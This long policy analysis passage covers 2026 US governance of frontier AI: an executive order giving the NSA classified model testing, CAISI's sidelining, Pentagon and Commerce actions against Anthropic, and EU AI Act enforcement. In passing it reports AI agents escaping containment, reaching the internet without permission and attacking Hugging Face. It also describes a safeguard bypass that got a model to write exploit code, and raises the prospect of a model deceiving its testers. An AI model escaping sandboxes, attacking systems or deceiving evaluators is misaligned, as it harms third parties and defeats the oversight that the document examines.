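Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft order would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March, reportedly led the opposition to the draft. He welcomed the final version, which cut the period to 30 days, because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

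Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and then says that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Section 2, on defence against hackers, gives the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and other bodies 30 days to start hardening government networks. It also directs the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and others, to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

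Section 3, on the models themselves, gave three agencies 60 days to design a system for testing them: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cybersecurity arm of Homeland Security. Its central term, "covered frontier model", means a model whose hacking ability passes a threshold in the tests.

| Step | Who is in charge | Can a developer decline? | What the public can see |
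|---|---|---|---|
| Write the tests and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting Commerce and White House officials | No | Nothing; the tests are classified |
| Decide that a model is "covered" | The NSA's director, consulting CISA, White House officials and others in the Pentagon | No | No public definition of the term |
| Hand over a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | The developer, by agreement with the government | Yes | Nondisclosure rules apply |
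| Choose the trusted partners who get early access | The developer and the government together | Yes | No published criteria |

Commerce had only a limited consulting role. The order lists the department, acting through NIST's director, among those to be consulted on the design of the system, but not among those whom the NSA's director consults before designating a model. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing models under its two names since the Biden administration.

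The voluntary part of the scheme also begins later than the White House's description implied. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, on a developer's position: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order has officials share assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did.

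Under another clause, nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The clause leaves intact any powers the government has under other laws, so it is weaker than the prohibition some news reports described. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concluded that developers could in theory release a model despite the government's concerns, but that they knew the possible consequences.

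The order is entirely about people who misuse AI or attack it. Section 4, for example, directs prosecutors to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, which assumes a human culprit. Some of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission by the end of May, days before Trump signed the order, but nothing in the text suggests that its drafters knew about this or had such a case in mind. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a longer shift from "AI safety", which includes giving models good values, to "AI security", which means protecting systems from outside threats.

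Issuing the order seems to have broken no normal rule, since presidents issue orders all the time and this one appeared in full three days after the signing. The classified benchmark is the best candidate for an exceptional measure. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a law firm's guide for clients, contrasts the benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying AI by risk are public. But governments have always kept some of their knowledge of hacking secret, and a test of hacking ability could reasonably fall under the same practice.

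The NSA was by far the best placed of the three agencies in charge to test frontier AI, which partly explains the choice. According to the Brennan Center, CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump and had no Senate-confirmed head, while the Treasury knew about threats to banks but little about AI in general. The NSA had suffered a political purge of its leadership in 2025, but had escaped the steepest cuts. Its capability doesn't explain why the White House left out CAISI, which was already doing this work.

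### CAISI loses its voice

On 9 June, a week after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect. CAISI could still test models, but only for other parts of the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the *Journal*'s account, which rests on unnamed sources. The *Journal* described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and said that some of their colleagues thought it gave CAISI's existing work to a new group.

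This resembles the competition between agencies that Balzacq and Bigo describe. The White House had also begun to weaken CAISI well before June. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic had therefore helped to weaken CAISI before the NSA took on its testing role.

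Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his departure on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. So the main civilian testing office had no permanent head when the public first learned of a serious incident involving rogue AI agents.

Two members of Congress from opposite parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign states might steal or sabotage AI systems. But he asked that CAISI be able to work alongside the NSA and publish its findings "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on them. His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, whose security flaws American businesses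 could avoid only if they knew about them.

Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the White House had removed CAISI's leaders and why the office had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna was unsure whether Fall had left voluntarily, writing on the first page that Fall "resigned" and on the second that, according to public reporting, Fall had been ousted. He also mentioned reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had escaped from a test environment that month.

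Budd and Khanna both defended a civilian office's right to publish by pointing to China. In securitization theory's usual account, talk of foreign rivals supports secrecy, but they used it to argue for openness. The China argument may also have been the only one likely to work on this administration. However, it is a much stronger defense of reports on Chinese models than of reports on American ones.

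NIST's list of CAISI's published work since June includes assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai and a joint study with Britain of Kimi K3's hacking ability, all released after the instruction to pause. The list includes no new assessment of an American model. An American hospital can therefore read about the weaknesses of Chinese AI, but it has to rely on what developers and foreign governments choose to say about the models it is more likely to use.

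ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, overstated the case when it said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI then released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, which is draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Anyone may comment on it until 22 February 2027.

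The rest of the Associated Press's account is more worrying for CAISI's independence. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring CAISI more prominence and money.

In early December 2026, CAISI was still testing models and writing guidance. It had an annual allocation of $10 million, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, was also its acting director. Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports, and CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

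NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* kept its official mandate on paper. Its page still calls the office industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations. But the order made the decisive tests of hacking ability classified, so they now fall outside that role.

In the summer a House committee worked on a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's duties into law, raise its budget to $20 million and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer's sources said that some lawmakers had considered moving it to other departments, including Energy, State and the Pentagon. A move to the Pentagon would give the testers more money and influence, but it would end the separation between civilian and military testing that CAISI's supporters want to preserve.

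### Tester and customer

The White House finished its testing framework in August. It told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Officials told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the programme would cover only the most advanced American products.

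These limits make sense if the purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking tools, but less sense as protection against an outbreak of rogue agents. Once an open-weight model is public, nobody can recall it, and a rogue agent built on one could run on any suitable computer without the developer's help. A review before release would therefore be most valuable for open-weight models.

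The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence industry meeting, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies in the discussions or say whether any had already handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a company's service as an ordinary customer, running a copy on a government machine, or testing a model against classified networks.

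Kosiba was talking at least as much about using AI as about checking it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, three days after the executive order, had told the national security agencies to give their staff broad access to the best frontier models. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA was experimentally using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. The agency was also assessing whether Mythos could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that in September the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate described plans for AI to help analysts sort through the intelligence it collects.

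The NSA therefore tests models for dangerous hacking ability while also wanting models that hack well. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and oversaw its safety. The NSA's tests may still be accurate, since its experts know well what makes a good hacking tool and have good reason to measure one carefully. But the conflict could affect what the agency does after a test. If a model were exceptionally good at breaking into foreign networks, the agency might prefer to delay its release and use it in the meantime, whether or not the delay made the public safer.

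The armed forces have gone further towards using such agents themselves. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage programme at Army Cyber Command. The command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, wants AI agents that can navigate an adversary's systems on their own and are capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". It sent one of the documents to possible contractors.

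David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that this was "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems had already attacked targets that nobody intended. The break-outs support his point. One of Anthropic's models confused two targets with the same name, and a military agent that made the same mistake could hit a hospital or a neutral country.

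ECHOTRIBBLE would also affect the response to an outbreak, since a cyber command might need autonomous agents to wipe copies of a rogue AI from foreign servers fast enough. But these agents would also be hacking other people's computers, and victims might have trouble telling them apart from the rogue ones.

### From hacking to rogue behaviour

The government's first joint guidance on rogue agents, written by CAISI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, came out on 16 October, five months after the first unauthorized message at OpenAI and three months after the disclosures. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. These include technical controls, monitoring, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before work resumes.

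The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. This closes the gap in the June order, which covered only human culprits. The ninth practice is to notify the government and the tenth is to share information publicly, so the guidance treats openness and a role for the NSA as compatible.

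The guidance is the clearest sign that the NSA's work has spread from hacking to rogue behaviour. The agency's formal role came before the reported AI escape, so it was not a response to it. The NSA was using Mythos in April and had its formal role by 2 June, and the instruction to stop publishing was public by 9 June. When Hugging Face reported the attack in July, officials already had an agency, a classified testing process and relationships with the companies that they could use for the new problem.

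The break-outs may still have strengthened the intelligence agencies' position. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the SI Force, the White House body that coordinates AI policy. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, but none from Commerce. However, Trump's announcement was about American leadership and improving people's lives, and he made no claim in it about survival. He also gave the body the job of talking to consumers and religious organizations.

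The Paris School explains this sequence better than the Copenhagen School. There was alarm in the spring, but no single speech turned AI into a security issue, and no audience accepted it as one through a vote or ruling. Authority shifted through an order that officials described as voluntary, an instruction to a small office, and one agency's existing use of the model. This suggests that much of the contest over who takes charge of an outbreak may be settled beforehand, in arguments about something else.

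### What secrecy protects

One reason to classify the tests is that a good test of hacking ability contains good hacking problems. If the NSA published its benchmark, attackers could learn which kinds of flaw the latest models find most easily, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The problems may also reveal how the NSA breaks into foreign systems. Companies may also be more open if they know that rivals will not see the results.

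Semafor's columnist adds that there may be little to hide yet. He compares frontier AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to make safe, and says few people expect that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. He thinks the framework mainly gives the government early warning, some of which it would want to keep private for its own offensive use. His description fits the programme as it stands, which is a reason not to call it safety testing.

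Advocates of openness point out that the government doesn't use secret methods to approve drugs or cars. Federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results, so buyers can compare cars and engineers can challenge the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a more specific fault in the June order: the NSA's director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, and no outsider can catch an error. The federation has made arguments of this kind since it grew out of the atomic scientists' campaign of 1945.

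Its modest remedy is to have research centres that already work for the government under contract, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments without publishing them, and to have NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres take no money from AI developers and would probably catch technical mistakes. But they depend on the Pentagon, which would also choose which of them got the job, so they may be less likely to question whether a secret test should exist.

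The risk of publishing test results depends on what they reveal. A working attack on hospital software should stay secret until the hospitals have repaired it. Criminals would gain far less from learning that a model can carry out such attacks, how testers established this and whether its safeguards stopped them, since they can find out by trying the model. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. If that was safe to publish about a Chinese model that anyone can download, it is hard to see why similar findings about an American model would be more dangerous after its release. The case for secrecy is stronger before release, because the developer can still fix the problem.

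Security researchers often handle software flaws in a similar way, telling the manufacturer first, allowing a fixed time for repairs and then publishing. The June order has a 30-day limit for access to a model but no deadline for releasing the results. The secrecy could therefore outlast the reason for it, as it did with much of the information that Congress made secret in 1946.

### The encryption findings

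In December the public learned a little about what the NSA had been doing in its new role. On the 2nd the agency urged the operators of sensitive networks to move quickly to newer forms of encryption. On the 5th Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they saw no immediate threat and that the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms or describe their methods.

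A day later, VandeHei (2026) gave the history in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results and complete the work.

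VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release. He writes that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He approves of it, calling the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

If his account is right, it is the best evidence so far that securitization can produce restraint. Senator Sanders publicly asked the companies for a pause in the name of humanity, and they did not adopt it. Officials privately asked for a much smaller pause on national security grounds, and may have got at least part of it. Congress had passed no law that would have helped. A civilian regulator with a public docket might have struggled to raise the subject without showing codebreaking agencies around the world where to look.

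This account warrants caution. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused, and he does not say when the request came. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses, so either the request came late or some of the work continued. The companies had brought the problem to the government themselves and might have slowed down without being asked. The pause also applied to only one line of research. The headline about slowing down AI is based more on the rejected models than on the pause, but VandeHei does not name them or say why they were rejected.

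The NSA also had its own interests. Part of its job is to break other countries' codes, and it gains if companies stop publishing attacks on encryption that it can still study in secret. Nobody has shown that it did so here. But a request for restraint is easier to trust from a body with nothing to gain, and in that respect CAISI, which had received the same warnings from the companies, would have been more credible. VandeHei says that only the NSA has the skill and staff to test top models and manage an encryption crisis. That is probably true of the encryption crisis, but Transformer's description of CAISI's staff suggests that, for testing models in general, the difference between the two agencies is largely money.

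The secrecy also delayed the work of replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and government offices. That work takes years, and the people who have to do it could not respond to a danger they had not heard of. Officials had to weigh this delay against the risk that disclosure would set off a race to find the same weaknesses. They waited for months, then went public sooner than the companies expected, with specific instructions about what to do. This was a fairly good use of secrecy, because it ended and the disclosure was useful.

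The decision to reject models is harder to defend. In securitization theory's terms, asking a company to pause breaks no normal rule, because the company can refuse. Blocking a model may break one, because the published order states that it creates no licensing power. The administration has not named another law that it used, and if it relied on pressure, the companies had no decision to appeal. The audience that accepted the measure was a few executives who depended on the government's goodwill.

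Success with encryption does not mean that the same arrangement would work for rogue agents. The NSA acted on a danger it understood better than anyone, and the companies could measure their progress towards it. The agency has no comparable record of judging whether a model will ignore its instructions. The June order does not direct it to test for this, and CAISI's mandate refers to "demonstrable risks", giving hacking and biological and chemical weapons as examples. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its testers could fall below the classified threshold, and neither agency would have a clear duty to stop it.

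## The Pentagon's and Commerce Department's measures against Anthropic

Officials have not said what law, if any, let them reject unreleased models. They did cite laws for two measures earlier in 2026, both against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from its two newest models. Neither measure concerned a rogue agent, but an outbreak would give officials reason to use the same powers again.

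### A contract dispute over weapons and surveillance

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and to hack, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon at first accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

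According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law predates what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, replied that other companies had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department.

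On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

The Pentagon had a better argument than its ultimatum suggests. Armed forces need to know that software will work in battle, and nobody can fully inspect a large AI model for hidden flaws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said Anthropic had wanted officers to call it in real time for exceptions to its rules, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused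 some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a commander would not want to discover such a limit in the middle of a mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted that Anthropic was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This was a securitizing move that named a company as the threat, and its first audience, the federal agencies, accepted it almost at once. The Treasury, the State Department and several others stopped using Claude within days.

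The written justification came later, in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had made separate designations under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). It filed both cases on 9 March.

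In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law she applied defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. But Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off its models once the Pentagon has them, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government's only remaining argument was that officials had lost "trust" in Anthropic, which they said was partly because the company had criticized them in the press.

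Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond first, without any urgency that would justify doing so. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers but could not impose these penalties. She also pointed out that agencies were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model at the same time, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Based on her findings, the designation would fail both the legal test and Floyd's test of sincerity.

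The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent dealt with whether Anthropic met the law's definition of such a risk.

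The two courts disagreed about how much proof officials must give a court once they say that national security is at stake, though the rulings don't strictly contradict each other because the statutes differ. Judge Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model and found almost none. The Washington majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

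Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

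### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cyber defenders. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model without a government licence. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

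Lutnick was using export controls, which normally govern the transfer of sensitive goods and know-how to foreigners. They allow Commerce to send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation would require. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

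The law probably does not extend this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. But someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the question.

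The letter did not explain the concern behind it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company benefits from this conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

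The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It did not restrict Americans' access, although an American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Commerce allowed organizations on an approved list to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

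### Who pressed for which outcome

Lutnick signed the letter, but he doesn't seem to have been the main decision-maker. Transformer describes David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders competing for influence over the president, with Lutnick apparently less influential. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for demands friendlier to industry and closer to what Sacks wanted. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, with little effect on the decision.

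The administration's public explanation was brief. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked who did it, he pointed to CAISI. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, as the *Wall Street Journal* had reported. The Brennan Center noted suspicions that the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic had played a part, which the administration's allies denied.

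Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the letter the formal review they would give an ordinary licence application. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was being made through private letters to single companies.

### Who may use a frontier model

Louise Marie Hurel, of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, applied securitization theory to these events while Fable was still offline. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, she argues that the export letter and the executive order of 2 June moved decisions about access to frontier models out of open politics and into national security, where a few people make them on terms that outsiders can't see. She expects three consequences:

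- **Fragmentation:** companies and governments each set their own levels of access, often without published criteria or any recourse for those they refuse. The European Union can also demand access to models, but under a published law.
- **Exclusion:** users outside the United States can lose a model overnight. Allies will therefore try to build their own, and poorer countries may turn to Chinese models that anyone can download.
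- **Capture:** each company negotiates with Washington alone, and one that the Pentagon has just blacklisted can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request.

Capture has the most evidence. Anthropic made its promises of 30 June at the end of such a negotiation. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers after a government request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the process in the executive order. Exclusion is harder to judge, because foreign customers got Fable back within three weeks.

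Hurel's starting point is less convincing, because companies, rather than open politics, had always decided who could use a frontier model. Anthropic chose the organizations that received Mythos in April, and Hurel traces the practice back to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Officials therefore took over a decision that executives had been making in private. Lutnick also made no public claim that anyone's survival was at stake, so the letter is a better example of an exceptional measure than of a securitizing speech.

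There is a reasonable case for acting as quickly as Commerce did. If a bypass really gave criminals a powerful hacking tool, weeks of public comment would advertise it while the model stayed online. A letter can stop access the same evening, and officials can restore access if they turn out to be wrong, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital. Hurel accepts that standards bodies often move too slowly, and proposes agreeing on minimum disclosure rules first. But the need for speed doesn't explain why Commerce withheld its reasons from the company that had to fix the problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

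### The same powers in an outbreak

An "is informed" letter could be useful if rogue agents were running on their developer's own servers, as OpenAI's were in July. Commerce issued its letter three days after Fable's release, and Anthropic obeyed it that night. The law might fit an escaped model better than it fitted Fable, because sending a model's weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a foreigner's question is. But a licence requirement, like a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, could not reach copies running outside the developer's servers.

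The letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. Tech Policy Press reports that they regained access to Mythos only with the partial clearance two weeks later. During an outbreak of rogue agents, such a ban could also hinder the response, because some of the people who best understood the agents might be unable to work on them.

Courts would probably rule too late to correct such a mistake. Judge Lin's first order took 17 days, which is fast for a lawsuit but slow compared with how quickly software can copy itself. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude from its systems was due to pass about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. The appeals court's reasoning in April would also apply with more force in an outbreak, when one company's losses would look even smaller beside the danger.

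If the Pentagon led the response, the officials in charge might want fewer limits on AI than the developer did. Michael said in his memorandum that Anthropic had become a greater risk when it insisted on terms stricter than the law. An official who thought this way could treat a developer's safety restrictions as an obstacle and use the emergency to remove them. Suppliers also have less reason to object than before. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lets the government end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. The presidential memorandum also bans unlawful surveillance of Americans, but Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law still allows.

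Commerce is a civilian department, but its measure was more secretive than the Pentagon's. Hegseth announced the Pentagon's measure on social media and had to defend it in court with a written record. Lutnick sent a private letter, which the public could read only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Civilian control of an outbreak would therefore not guarantee openness, just as it did not for atomic energy in 1946. Congress would also have to specify what the agency must publish and how soon a company could respond.

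## The European Union and Britain: civilian bodies facing the same incidents

The European Union had settled much of this before the break-outs. Its 2024 AI Act specifies which officials may question an AI developer, what they may demand and when the developer can object. These officials work in the AI Office, a civilian unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Britain had no comparable law. It had an AI Security Institute, part of a civilian ministry, that tests models when their developers agree. Neither government has publicly given its armed forces or intelligence agencies a role like the NSA's.

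### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The Act's strictest rules for AI models cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and the Act presumes systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold is public, whereas the NSA's is classified. Under Article 55, developers must test these models, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. According to McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the European Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. The Act does not define an AI agent, but the Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for models reach most agents.

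Those duties began in August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it.
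- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The 7 per cent in some press reports is the maximum for banned uses of AI.)

The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that developers also have a right to be heard before the Commission acts, except in an emergency. Orrick read the Act as giving the Commission no direct power to interview staff or inspect premises, but in July 2026 the Commission said it could interview employees during investigations. If Orrick is right, investigators may have to rely heavily on what a company chooses to write down.

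RUSI's Louise Marie Hurel points out that giving the job to a regulator makes developers reluctant to let the AI Office see their models, because it can punish them.

The AI Office has a small staff for the work it does. When members of the European Parliament asked about its capacity after Anthropic announced Mythos, 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office added 38 people in the summer and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

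### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 1 September the Commission said it had sent questions to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes this as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, later said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

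Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-outs. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and formally requested more detail on the attacks and on whether they had affected organizations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

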